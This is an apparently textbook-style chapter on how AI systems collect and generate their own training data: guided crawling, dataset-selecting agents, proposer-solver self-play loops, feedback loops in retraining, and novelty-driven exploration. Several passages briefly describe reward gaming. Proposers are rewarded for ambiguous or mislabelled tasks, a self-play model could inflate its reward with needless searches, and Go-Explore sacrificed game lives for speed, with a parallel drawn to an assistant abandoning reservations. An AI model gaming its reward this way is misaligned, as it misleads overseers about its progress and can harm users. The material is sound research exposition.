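Averaging can underrate pages that match rare but genuine targets. If only three of the web assistant's target pages concern prescriptions, a useful pharmacy page will score poorly because its other 12 neighbours are about something else. Averaging also doesn't remove frequent errors, so twenty copies of the same error page in the target set would still lead the system to select more error pages.

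The training-error reward caused much the same problem as the noisy TV. It favoured images whose altered versions were hard to match, whether or not they showed food.

Li and colleagues compared Internet Explorer, which uses similarity to the target as a reward, with a method that searches by similarity directly. The direct search used a larger CLIP model to find the images in LAION-5B nearest to each target image. Both methods drew on the same collection and downloaded the same number of images, but the model learned less from the direct search. On a test that classifies each image by its nearest neighbours, the direct search scored 81.6% on pets against 87.0% for Internet Explorer, 67.8% against 76.1% on VOC2007, and 96.6% against 98.8% on flowers.

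Li and colleagues suggest that the direct search found images too similar to those the model already had. A query for "labrador retriever" returns dogs in new poses and places, and the reward then removes irrelevant results. They did not test this explanation separately, but it fits the results. A builder can reasonably direct a search with something broader than similarity, such as words, and then use similarity to filter the results.

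### Following links between pages

*Internet Explorer* showed in 2023 that a directed search could improve small image models. *Craw4LLM* (Yu, Liu and Xiong, 2025) applied a similar idea to text for language models. A web crawler fetches pages and follows their links to others. Ordinary crawlers prioritize pages with many incoming links, but most of the text they collect is of little use for training, and developers often discard over 90% of a crawl.

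Craw4LLM uses a text classifier's ratings instead, but it has to fetch a page before it can rate it. It fetches every new page that the current batch links to, rates them all, and adds the 10,000 highest-rated pages in its queue to the dataset. Then it follows the links on those pages. The method works because highly rated pages tend to link to one another, so Craw4LLM can use links to choose where to search next, as Internet Explorer uses similar meanings.

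Yu and colleagues simulated this on a stored snapshot of 900 million English pages and trained a 411-million-parameter language model on the 20 million pages selected. The model achieved 95.3% of the score of one trained on pages sampled from the top-rated tenth of the snapshot. Models trained on pages from random crawling and from crawling by incoming links achieved 78.1% and 69.5%. When these two crawling methods could collect twice as many pages and keep the better half, the figures rose to 87.7% and 83.3%.

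Yang and colleagues combine the 95% with a figure of 21% from a different comparison. The 21% comes from Yu and colleagues' estimate that a crawler guided by incoming links would need 96 million pages to match Craw4LLM's 20 million. But Craw4LLM also fetched pages that it rated and didn't use. Including those pages, Craw4LLM's total was 48% of what the other crawler would need, so it would roughly halve traffic to websites instead of cutting it by four-fifths.

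Following links can also miss useful pages. After about 13 million pages, Craw4LLM began to find fewer top-rated pages, probably because the snapshot lacked links to those that remained. The web assistant would have a similar problem with refund forms, which are often behind a login or at the end of a purchase, where links from other sites don't reach.

### Dividing effort among websites

A crawler can also generalise from a few pages to the rest of a website. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) found that differences between hosts (roughly, websites) account for about half of the variation in page ratings. This share was between 43% and 62% for each of ten classifiers. The rest of the variation is between pages on the same host. Ostendorff works for the Common Crawl Foundation, whose web archive is a major source of text for language models.

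His method fetches three pages from every host, rates them, and fetches the remaining pages from the hosts with the best samples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the web assistant's builders can fetch 1,000 pages in total from 100 shops that have 100 pages each. At ten of the shops, half the pages are useful, and at the other 90, 5% are. Fetching ten pages from every shop yields about 95 useful pages. Fetching three from each and the other 700 from the shops with the best samples yields about 300. If the builders knew in advance which ten shops were good, they could get 500. Much of the gap between 300 and 500 comes from the 300 pages used for sampling, and the rest from good shops whose three sampled pages happened to be poor.

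In simulations on real crawls, sampling hosts first produced up to 7.8 times as many highly rated pages per fetch as treating all hosts equally. The advantage fell to 1.7 times as the budget grew, because a crawler that can fetch almost everything gains little from choosing. The rank correlation between a host's sample and its remaining pages was 0.53 with three pages and 0.57 with five, and levelled off at 15 to 20 pages. Giving more of the budget to hosts central to the web's link network, as Common Crawl does, hardly improved on equal treatment.

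Across 5.7 million hosts, Ostendorff also found almost no correlation (−0.08) between how fully Common Crawl had covered a host and the share of its pages that a quality filter accepted. He estimates that one crawl in 2024 left out 58 million good pages whose addresses Common Crawl already had, and that 62% of them were on 6.5% of the hosts. He assumes that a host's unfetched pages are as good as its fetched ones. Common Crawl aims for a broad sample of the web, so the mismatch doesn't mean it is failing at its goal.

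The simulations reused pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, and Ostendorff trained no model on the results. Sampling also passes on the classifier's biases. The classifier in Craw4LLM gave non-English hosts a median score of 0.29 and English hosts a median of 0.0005. This difference could not distort Yu and colleagues' experiment, which used only English pages, but on the open web it would make a crawler select by language as well as quality. The web assistant's builders could reduce this bias by ranking sites within each language.

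### Letting a language model pick the sources

Language models offer another way to generalise, since their training text already describes many websites and datasets. Most of the newest systems use this approach. The Pioneer Agent of Atreja and colleagues searches the web for suitable datasets and code when it starts with only a task description. Liu and colleagues instruct their agent to compare real examples from the candidate sources and keep several that differ meaningfully.

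These agents can tell from a dataset's description that, for example, its answers are in the wrong format, but they don't necessarily adapt their choices to the model they are training. Wang and colleagues measured the overlap between the datasets chosen in different runs of *ParetoRSI-Gym* by dividing the number that both runs used by the number that either used. The overlap was 0.24 for two runs of the same agent and 0.07 for runs of different agents. It was no higher when two runs of one agent trained the same model (0.23) than when they trained different ones (0.25). The choice of datasets apparently depended more on the agent than on the model being trained.

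They also explored less over time, adding fewer new datasets in each round. On average, the five subjects' shares of the training data hardly changed, but single runs could be lopsided. One Codex run spent its whole last round on code. Internet Explorer's method of reserving a fixed share of every round for concepts outside the top 250 would have prevented both problems.

The software around the model matters too. Wang and colleagues ran the same DeepSeek model in three agent programs. The average gain on the held-out tests was 4.3 points with Codex, 2.6 with Claude Code and 0.2 with CheetahClaw. They ran each program only once, so chance may explain part of the difference.

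*From Intent to Improvement* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes AgenticDS, a system that separates choosing a dataset from checking it. A language model acting as a planner turns a request into a search plan that lists hard requirements, such as a licence, separately from preferences. Ordinary software runs the plan on a snapshot of Hugging Face, removing datasets that clearly break a requirement but keeping those with incomplete descriptions. A language model acting as a critic then examines each candidate's description, sample entries and how the search found it. If the results fall short, the planner revises the search.

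The software can also find poorly described datasets through related items. For a request about Python programming, it might find a model trained for that purpose and then look up the model's training data. Adding these datasets straight to the ranking made the results worse, but adding them after the critic's check made the results better. Image search similarly used a broad method to propose candidates and a stricter one to select among them.

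On 200 test requests, AgenticDS scored 18.9% higher than a commercial agent on a standard ranking measure of how well the top ten datasets match human needs. Chen and colleagues also trained three models on the top five datasets from each search system, and the AgenticDS datasets gave the highest accuracy in mathematics, code and medicine. These accuracy results are more direct evidence of the datasets' value than the ranking score.

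The web assistant's builders could combine these methods. A language model would list kinds of shops and tasks likely to cause trouble, and a fixed program would fetch three to five pages from each site and score the site by comparing them with tasks that had failed in users' sessions. The program would then divide the remaining budget among sites according to their scores, reserving a set share for sites it had never visited. Because that share is set in the program's code, it doesn't depend on the language model's choices.

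## Generating data instead of collecting it

When a search doesn't find the training data an AI system needs, the system can generate it. For example, a crawler can't find a refund form behind a customer's login, or a record of a request that no user has made yet.

### When generation is the better choice

Generating data also helps when collecting it is slow or risky. An AI agent that practises checkout on a live online shop places real orders, whereas a simulated shop can be reset in a second. Generation works best when something other than the model can check the answers, because checking is often much easier than solving. For example, a sorting program may take hours to write, but anyone can run it to confirm that it sorts a list.

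A model can learn from examples it generates, even when they contain no new facts. If it solves a kind of problem one time in three, training on the successful attempts makes it succeed more often. But generation cannot supply facts about the world that neither the model nor the checker reviewing its examples has. Suppose a shop cut its returns period from 30 days to 14 after its web assistant was trained. The assistant could write a thousand practice conversations about returns, and all of them would give the old rule. A second copy of the model would approve them all, but a checker that can open the shop's current returns page would catch the error. What a model can learn from its own examples therefore depends heavily on the checker.

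### The proposer-solver loop

The proposer and the solver usually start as copies of one model. If the web assistant practised in a simulated shop, a round would go like this:

1. The proposer writes a task, such as returning one of two shirts that a customer bought with a gift card. Its prompt may include earlier tasks, a document or a sub-goal.
2. A checker rejects malformed or impossible tasks and establishes what counts as success. Here, the shop's database should show one refund, paid to the gift card.
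3. The solver attempts the task several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ.
4. The checker scores each attempt, and the solver trains on the scores by reinforcement learning.
5. The share of successful attempts determines the proposer's reward, and the proposer trains on that.

As the solver improves, it succeeds at the old tasks nearly every time, so the proposer stops getting rewarded for them and has to write harder ones. This gives the system a curriculum that nobody had to write, but the proposer chooses tasks by difficulty, which is only loosely related to what users need.

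### Why proposers aim for medium difficulty

Solvers in these loops usually learn by comparing several attempts at the same task. Training subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward and makes the above-average attempts more likely. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the differences are zero and the solver learns nothing from the task.

The variance of the reward measures how much the attempts differ. Let the reward R be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let p be the solver's chance of success. The average reward is p. Since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, the average of R² is also p, so

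variance = average of R² − (average of R)² = p − p² = p(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is 1 − 2p, which is zero at p = 0.5. The variance is therefore greatest, at 0.25, when the solver succeeds half the time. It falls to 0.09 at p = 0.9 and to zero when the solver always succeeds or always fails.

A group of five attempts at a task with p = 0.5 includes both successes and failures 94% of the time. At p = 0.9 the figure is 41%, so most groups give the solver no training signal.

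The argument supports medium difficulty better than it supports a p of exactly one half. Many systems also divide the differences by the group's standard deviation, which makes the average squared difference 1 in any mixed group. The value of p then matters mostly because it affects how often groups are mixed, and that hardly changes for middle values of p. With five attempts, at least 83% of groups are mixed for any p between 0.3 and 0.7.

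*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more formal argument, citing a result that the distance between the current solver and an optimal one is at least p(1 − p) / (2β²), where p is the solver's success rate and β is a setting that controls how random its answers stay. This is only a lower limit, so a solver that succeeds 10% of the time may well have more to learn than one that succeeds 50% of the time, even though its limit is lower.

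### Three ways to check an answer

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model to both propose and solve tasks, and checks answers by running code. As proposer, the model writes a short Python program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. As solver, it predicts the output from the program and input, finds an input that makes the program produce a given output, or writes a program that fits example inputs and outputs. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the fraction of the solver's attempts that succeed, or zero if all succeed or all fail.

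The system started with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Training raised a seven-billion-parameter coding model's average score on programming and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2% to 50.4%. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although the training used only code. The best other model in the comparison, which had been trained on 57,000 human-written problems, averaged 48.6%.

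R-Zero has no outside checker and relies on a vote. The proposer and solver are separate copies of a model, and the proposer writes mathematics questions. The solver answers each one ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label, meaning the answer that training treats as correct. The proposer's reward is

1 − 2 × |p − ½| − penalty for repetition

with a minimum of zero. Here p is the share of answers that match the label, and the penalty grows with the number of similar questions in the batch. In each round, the system generates 8,000 questions and keeps those for which three to seven of the ten answers match the label.

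The most common answer can be right even when most answers are wrong. If four of ten answers agree on 12 and the other six are all different, 12 is probably correct, and training on it makes the solver more reliable. But if five answers contain the same mistake, the resulting wrong answer becomes the label, and training makes the mistake more common. Over three rounds, a 4B model's average rose from 42.6% to 49.1% on seven mathematics benchmarks and from 26.3% to 31.2% on general reasoning.

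*Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and the University of Illinois, gives both the proposer and the solver a search engine over Wikipedia. The proposer receives a document and the number of linked facts, or hops, that its question must involve. A three-hop question might lead from a bridge to its designer and then to the city where the designer was born. The proposer searches for each link, then writes a question and an answer. Its instructions require the source passages to support the answer. The solver then has to find that answer.

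On seven question-answering benchmarks, Dr. Zero's 3B model averaged 32.6%. Search-R1, a similar agent that learned from human-written questions, averaged 32.7%. With 7B models, Dr. Zero averaged 37.2% and Search-R1 averaged 38.4%. Without this training, the same 3B and 7B models scored 27.0% and 30.4% when they were simply given retrieved passages.

The seed documents account for much of the result. Without them, the 3B model's score after one round fell from 30.4% to 24.5%, the largest drop from any change that Yue and colleagues tested. When they gave R-Zero a search tool, it averaged 25.6%, and about 96% of the questions they sampled from it needed only one hop. A model that writes questions from memory apparently still writes mostly simple ones, even when it can search.

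Of the three checkers, only the vote adds no outside information. Running a program produces an output the model may not have been able to predict, and the search engine supplies facts from Wikipedia. For the web assistant, a simulated shop works like the code executor because its database records what each click did. The assistant still needs live sites for whatever the simulator leaves out.

### How bad tasks earn a reward

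The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate, which can be moderate for reasons unrelated to a task's value. The table shows the reward for a task that the solver attempts five times. It leaves out R-Zero's repetition penalty and Dr. Zero's extra points for correct formatting. For R-Zero, a success is an answer that matches the vote.

| Successes out of 5 | p(1 − p) | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Dr. Zero |
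|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only R-Zero gives the highest reward to tasks that the solver gets right about half the time. Absolute Zero and Dr. Zero give it to tasks that the solver barely manages, and their formulas are the same apart from a constant factor. It isn't clear which reward is better. When Yue and colleagues tried one that peaks at one half, the average score across seven benchmarks after one round was 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for their own reward. But the whole difference came from Bamboogle, the benchmark on which their 3B model's scores varied most between repeated evaluations. On the other six, the reward that peaks at one half scored slightly higher, at 32.0% against 31.8%.

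The source of the labels matters more than the shape of the reward. In Absolute Zero, Python computes the answer, so a task the solver gets right once in five attempts is hard. In Dr. Zero, the proposer supplies the answer, so the same success rate could also mean that the answer is wrong and the solver made the same mistake once.

This problem can grow as the solver improves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the proposer's questions have wrong answers, and that each attempt matches a wrong answer 10% of the time. If the solver gets the other questions right half the time, about 19% of the questions that earn the top reward have wrong answers. If the solver improves to 80% and the proposer's questions stay the same, the figure rises to about 85%, because questions with correct answers now rarely produce exactly one success. Writing harder questions reduces the problem, but the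 proposer is also more likely to get their answers wrong. Dr. Zero gives no difficulty reward when every attempt fails, which removes some wrong answers, but Yue and colleagues acknowledge that others remain.

Ambiguous questions are the main weakness of a vote. Suppose a question asks for the price of a $50 coat "with 20% off and a $10 voucher". Applying the discount first gives $30, and applying the voucher first gives $32. If the solver's answers divide evenly between the two, the question earns R-Zero's maximum reward and passes the filter. The filter does remove questions on which hardly any answers agree. Without it, the 4B model's general reasoning score fell from 31.2% to 26.7%, close to its starting score.

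A program that returns a random number poses the same problem as the noisy TV, because the solver can never learn to predict its output reliably. Absolute Zero therefore runs each program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ. A program that returns 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise would still pass this check 82% of the time. Absolute Zero also rejects programs that fail to run or that use packages that could harm the computer.

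A proposer can also repeat itself. In a Stanford student project, *CS224R Final Report*, a proposer wrote puzzles in which the solver had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The proposer soon settled on one hard kind of puzzle, and the solver became less accurate as training went on. The solver averaged 40.5%, compared with 59.0% for one trained on a fixed set of puzzles. The project included a reward for variety, but it was too weak. R-Zero's repetition penalty is stronger, and removing it lowered the mathematics score from 49.1% to 45.8%. Absolute Zero prompts the proposer with some of its earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different.

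### Grounding and regulating self-play

*SearchMaster* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company JD, deals with tasks that only look difficult. A proposer may read five documents and write a question that needs only one of them. When an untrained 9B model wrote 10,000 questions from an ordinary prompt, a judge model found that only 24% needed evidence from several documents. Another 47% needed one lookup, and 29% gave away the answer or lacked support.

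SearchMaster makes the proposer build a chain of evidence before writing a question. The proposer picks a person, place or fact in the seed document, finds a connected document, adds what it learns to the chain and repeats the process. Answering the question must require the whole chain. With this prompt, the untrained model's share of genuine multi-document questions rose to 46%, and after training it reached 79%.

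Four filters then remove tasks that involved too little searching, lack a required part, fail a check for validity and support, or have answers that a model can give from memory. A frozen copy of the original model makes the last two judgements and marks the solver's answers. Because this judge is frozen, the proposer and solver cannot train it to approve their work, but it also does not improve as the questions get harder.

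The reward for a task that passes depends on how much searching it needs. The solver makes eight attempts. If some succeed and some fail, the proposer receives

0.2 + 0.8 × min(h / 10, 1)

where h is the smallest number of different search queries in any successful attempt. If six attempts succeed after 12 queries each, one succeeds after two and one fails, h is 2 and the reward is 0.36, because the quick success has revealed a shortcut.

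Tan and colleagues compared this search-depth reward with one that peaks when half the attempts succeed. Under the success-rate reward, the tasks turned into shallow lookups as training went on, although their success rates still looked suitable. The easiest successful solution settled at two or three queries, whereas it stayed between eight and ten under the search-depth reward.

A third control limits how often the model opens documents compared with how often it searches. Without it, both roles opened more and more pages. In attempts with at least twice as many openings as searches, 56% of the extra openings returned to pages the model had already seen.

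The controls made a large difference on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult browsing questions. Ordinary self-play raised the 9B model's score from 30.1% to 45.2%. With evidence chains it reached 53.3%, with chains and the search-depth reward 57.7%, and with all three controls 60.2%. A 27B model rose from 54.5% to 72.3%. Both models also improved on five benchmarks that use the live web, although they had trained only on a stored collection of 15 million documents.

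The reward formulas still do nothing to discourage needless searches. Extra searches raise the proposer's reward and reduce the penalty for opening pages. Since one model plays both roles, it could learn to run searches it doesn't need. A builder who copies this design should track searches per correct answer on a held-out test.

None of these systems checks whether a task is useful for a particular purpose. The card game from the earlier example would pass every test of difficulty and correctness. The web assistant's builders could give the proposer failed user requests or sub-goals as seeds, much as Dr. Zero gives its proposer documents. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) similarly adds human examples to R-Zero's loop. The proposer's prompt includes a few of them, and the solver trains on medium-difficulty tasks from both the human and generated sets.

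### Where the gains stop

Most of the improvement from self-play tends to come early. The table gives average scores in per cent after each round, for R-Zero on mathematics and Dr. Zero on question answering. Dr. Zero's starting score is for the untrained model with retrieved passages.

| System and model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, 0.6B | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
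| R-Zero, 1.7B | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| R-Zero, 4B | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
| Dr. Zero, 3B | 27.0 | 30.4 | 31.9 | 32.6 | – |
| Dr. Zero, 7B | 30.4 | 36.6 | 37.2 | 36.0 | – |

R-Zero's 4B model gained 5.5 points in the first round and about one more over the next two rounds, then lost 2.6 points. Some of the first gain may come from better formatting, since R-Zero starts from base models like those in PostTrainBench. Dr. Zero's 7B model peaked in the second round, and the paper's main results use that score.

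R-Zero's labels became less accurate with each round. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treated its answers as correct. By this measure, label accuracy fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. In a separate check with Gemini, it fell from 71% to 56%, 49% and 42% over four rounds. The proposer was writing harder questions, as intended, and the solver's vote was less reliable on them.

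Wrong labels don't fully explain the decline. The 0.6B model began to decline after a round in which 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model reached its best score in a round with only 49% correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that model collapse, the loss of variety that can occur when a model trains on its own output, may also contribute. Using one model for both roles worsened the results. That version peaked after the first round, and by the third only 33% of its labels were correct.

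Larger models don't always improve for longer before a loop stalls. They did in R-Zero, and in Absolute Zero the 7B and 14B models kept improving after 200 training steps, while the 3B model levelled off on tasks like those it practised. But in Dr. Zero, the 3B model was still improving in the third round, when the 7B model declined. Yue and colleagues attribute some of the 7B model's instability to a software fault that encoded the same text inconsistently between searches.

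Training the proposer may matter less than one would expect from the design. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and just prompted the proposer, the 7B base model's average rose from 39.8% to 45.4%. Training both raised it to 46.8%. In R-Zero, an untrained proposer accounted for about two-thirds of the 8B model's gain in mathematics but only a third of the 4B model's. A builder could start with an untrained proposer and a good filter, and train the proposer only if the tasks become too easy.

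Some newer systems reportedly keep improving for more rounds. In *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models that process images as well as text, average accuracy was still rising after five rounds. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that trains along with the proposer and solver. To avoid learning from its own scores, the judge trains on pairs of answers that the system ranks by how it produced them. For example, an answer that the solver assembled from smaller steps ranks above one it wrote in a single attempt. This ranking will sometimes be wrong, because working in steps doesn't guarantee a better answer. The paper reports that the system improved through at least ten rounds, while the methods it was compared with declined after two.

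Generated data can also prepare a model to learn from human data. Huang and colleagues trained one 4B model on labelled mathematics problems and another on R-Zero's questions and then the same problems. The second scored 51.3% and the first 49.0%. The web assistant could similarly practise in simulated shops before training on the smaller, more expensive set of recordings from real ones.

Generating data this way takes a lot of computation. R-Zero's solver writes 80,000 answers per round just to label and filter the questions. SearchMaster may run 64 solver attempts for one seed document and train on only eight of them. Dr. Zero reduced the computation by writing one question per document instead of four and comparing each question's reward with the rewards of other questions that have the same number of hops. This cut the proposer's training from 85 GPU hours per round to 33, with a similar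 final score.

The web assistant's builders should therefore expect a few useful rounds from each setup. After each round, they can test the assistant on development tasks from real shops, have people check a sample of the generated labels, and keep the best version so far. If the test score stops rising while the labels remain accurate, new seed documents or a more varied simulator may help. If the labels are getting worse, the builders need a better checker before they try harder tasks, which would only add errors.

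## Avoiding local optima in data collection

Worsening labels cause some of the plateaus in self-play, but a loop can also stop improving even with correct labels if the model's own choices limit the data it receives.

### The bootstrap problem

Jiang and colleagues imagine that the web assistant starts to find good deals on Amazon. Each visit adds Amazon pages to its training data and its simulator, so it gets better at using Amazon and earns higher rewards there. It then goes there more often, until it stops visiting other shops, even though they may have much better deals. None of the data is false, and the assistant does perform best on Amazon, because it has practised there.

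The bootstrap problem arises when a model determines what data it trains on, and training on that data strengthens the behavior that produced it. The problem is also common outside data seeking. For example, a lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans.

### Why retraining cannot leave a fixed point

The mathematics comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which calls a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

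Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. Each round of retraining finds the parameters with the lowest average loss on data from the previous model. The parameters stop changing when they reach a point θ* for which

θ* = the θ that minimises the average of L(z, θ) over data z from D(θ*)

Here θ* is both the model that produces the data and the best model for that data, so retraining returns the same parameters. Gathering more data doesn't help, because it comes from the same distribution. If the assistant visits only Amazon, the average loss includes no pages from other shops, so a change that would help only on those pages doesn't lower it.

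A model that influences its own data can be the best one for that data without being the best choice overall. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and that each extra point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to the chance of heads. Retraining settles on a forecast of 75%, which is then exactly right. But a forecast of 83% has a slightly lower average squared error (0.183 compared with 0.188) because it makes the coin more predictable, even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. A data-seeking system could likewise lower its loss by collecting easier data, so its builders should measure success on tasks the system didn't choose.

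Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a fixed point if the loss has a suitable shape and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that convergence isn't guaranteed if any of the conditions fails. Large neural networks don't meet the condition on the loss, so retraining them might converge, cycle or keep changing the model.

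Perdomo and colleagues consider fixed points desirable because a model that has reached one no longer needs retraining, but Jiang and colleagues think a system meant to keep learning must avoid them. The difference comes from the model's purpose. A bank may be content with accurate predictions about its own customers, whereas the assistant is supposed to learn about shops it doesn't yet use.

Strong feedback doesn't always trap a model. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers outcomes that depend partly on the prediction and partly on something the model cannot influence, such as the quality of a video. His rule for each round of retraining is

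new prediction = (stable part + β × old prediction) / (1 + δ)

where β is the strength of the feedback and δ is a penalty on large predictions. When β is positive, the predictions converge if δ is greater than β − 1.

In an invented example, two videos have stable parts of 2 minutes for A and 1 minute for B, and β is 1.5 because the platform promotes videos that it expects people to watch. The platform first predicts, wrongly, 0 minutes for A and 4 for B. With δ = 2, its next three predictions are 0.67, 1.00 and 1.17 for A, and 2.33, 1.50 and 1.08 for B, so it ranks the better video first after three rounds. Without the penalty, both predictions would grow without limit and B would stay ahead.

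Hardt's proof requires that using the model never removes any kind of example from the data entirely. The platform can show A rarely, but it can't stop showing it. An assistant that never visits a shop breaks this condition, and no penalty can recover information that the data doesn't contain. The simplest remedy for the bootstrap problem is therefore to guarantee every source some visits.

### Reserving a share for exploration

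Suppose the assistant completes 70% of tasks at shop X and 50% at shop Y, but would reach 90% at Y after 200 visits. A greedy system sends every task to the shop with the higher current success rate, which is X, so it never learns how well it could do at Y.

If the system sends 5% of tasks to Y, it makes 200 visits there in 200 / 0.05 = 4,000 tasks. Even if its success rate at Y stayed at 50% throughout, it would fail only 200 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 40 more tasks than if it had used X. Once its success rate at Y reaches 90%, it avoids 20 failures for every 100 tasks it sends there instead of to X, so it makes up for the 40 within 200 such tasks.

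Exploration also has to last long enough. If success at Y rises steadily, it reaches only 60% after 50 visits, and a system that compared the shops at that point would give up on Y. The system could look at improvement instead of the current rate, but 50 visits provide weak evidence of improvement, because the standard error of a success rate is about seven percentage points after so few visits. Builders can set a minimum number of visits before the system may drop a source. They can also use practice sessions that stop before payment, so that users don't pay for failed orders.

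The number of tasks needed grows with the number of sources. If 100 shops share the 5%, each gets one task in 2,000, so visiting each one 200 times takes 400,000 tasks. At that scale, the system has to generalise between shops instead of testing each one.

A more basic limit is that a reserved share covers only sources already on the list. A shop that opened last week gets no visits, however large the share. The 10% that Internet Explorer reserves for low-ranked concepts has the same limit, since its vocabulary never changes. Jiang and colleagues argue more generally that even perfect exploration within a fixed dataset or simulator ends at the best model for that dataset or simulator, which is another fixed point.

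The list itself therefore has to grow. The assistant could add shops that users mention, follow links to unfamiliar sites, or ask a language model for kinds of shop that aren't on the list. Builders should reserve part of the exploration budget for recent additions, which would otherwise compete with sources the system already uses well.

### Searching for novelty

Earlier research on evolving robots explains why a system may need data sources that don't look useful. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) argues that rewarding progress towards a goal can lead a search away from it. Suppose a program evolves controllers for a two-legged robot by altering the best ones and testing the results. If it rewards the robot for falling as far forward as possible, it may produce controllers that are very good at falling but never develop into ones that can walk. The search then misses the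 stepping stones, which are intermediate results that lead to the goal but don't necessarily resemble it.

Novelty search ignores the goal. It rewards each new behaviour x for being different from earlier ones:

novelty(x) = (1/k) × Σ distance(x, μᵢ)

Novelty search scores a behaviour by summing its distances to the k most similar behaviours in the current population and an archive of past discoveries. The researcher decides what counts as a behaviour, such as the place where a robot ends up. Once the archive contains several ways of falling, another fall scores low, and a robot that stays upright for a while scores higher.

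Lehman and Stanley tested this in mazes with dead ends close to the goal. A search that rewarded closeness to the goal tended to get stuck in the dead ends. Novelty search reached the goal in significantly fewer attempts, and in harder mazes it nearly always succeeded while the other search almost always failed. Novelty search also produced two-legged robots that walked significantly farther.

These results show that ignoring a misleading objective can help, but a maze is a favourable setting for novelty search because a robot can end up in only a limited number of places. Lehman and Stanley say that the method isn't a panacea and suits problems in which the possible behaviours are limited. *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination* (Meyerson and Miikkulainen, 2017) points out that novelty search in a larger space can spend most of its effort in regions that will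 never lead to anything useful. The web is such a space, with a vast number of unfamiliar pages that have nothing to do with users' tasks.

Meyerson and Miikkulainen therefore combine novelty with a measure of performance, assuming that good stepping stones are often the best solutions of their kind. The combined method outperformed existing ones on problems that contain useful stepping stones. With this approach, the web assistant would explore many kinds of site but keep the most useful examples of each.

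### Returning to promising places

A search can also find a promising area and then lose it. *Go-Explore* (2019) names two ways this happens in reinforcement learning. In detachment, the agent stops visiting a promising area before fully exploring it, and later training gives it no reason to go back. In derailment, the agent tries to return but fails because exploration adds random actions along the way.

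The Go-Explore algorithm keeps an archive of interestingly different situations and how it reached them. It picks one, returns to it without exploring along the way, then explores from there and adds any new situations it finds to the archive. The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which players must do many things correctly before they earn any points. An earlier method, Bootstrapped DQN, scored 100 points. According to *First return, then explore* (2020), a later version of Go-Explore substantially exceeded the human record of 1.2 million.

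A web assistant's archive could hold situations such as a full basket just before checkout, along with the steps that led there. It could also hold sources that the loop stopped using and earlier versions of the model. Returning to an archived situation is easy in a simulator that can restore a saved state. On a live site, the product may have sold out, so the assistant has to learn how to get back.

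Returning to an earlier state can have side effects that the score doesn't count. The game doesn't penalize losing a life, and one version of Go-Explore learned to sacrifice lives to return to the entrance of a room faster. The web assistant might similarly abandon hundreds of reservations unless its rules forbid it.

### Stepping stones in POET

Novelty search and Go-Explore look for solutions to tasks that people have set. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, let the algorithm invent the tasks as well. POET trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses. It starts with flat ground and repeats three steps:

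1. Each agent trains on its own course.
2. Courses on which the agent scores at least 200 produce altered copies, for example with wider gaps. POET keeps only copies on which an agent already scores between 50 and 300, and favours the most unusual ones.
3. POET tests agents on one another's courses. If a visiting agent does better than the course's own agent, a copy of it takes over.

Wang and colleagues took three hard courses that POET had generated and solved, and trained new agents directly on each. An agent solves a course if it reaches the end with a score of at least 230, but the best scores from five attempts per course were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The agents had learned to walk up to a difficult obstacle and stop, because falling carried a 100-point penalty. Like an assistant that uses only shop X, they were stuck because they avoided the attempts that could have taught them to do better.

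Raising the difficulty gradually toward a target course didn't solve the problem. In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) chose 15 courses from the early, middle and late parts of five POET runs. They trained agents either directly on each course or on a series that started with flat ground and slowly changed into that course. With the same amount of computation as POET had used, both methods could solve early courses but did significantly worse on the middle and late ones. The agents that solved those courses in POET had reached them less directly, sometimes after training on courses that looked quite different.

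This comparison favours POET, because POET had already solved every test course. It doesn't show that POET would solve a course people had chosen beforehand, which is closer to what the web assistant's builders need.

The two versions of POET also show that learning can stall when the range of possible tasks is limited. The original described each course with a few numbers, such as the width of its gaps and the height of its stumps. It gradually ran out of different courses and stopped producing new, solvable challenges after about 20,000 iterations. The enhanced version generated terrain with a small neural network, which allowed far more shapes. It was still producing new challenges after 60,000 iterations, though slightly more slowly after the first 30,000.

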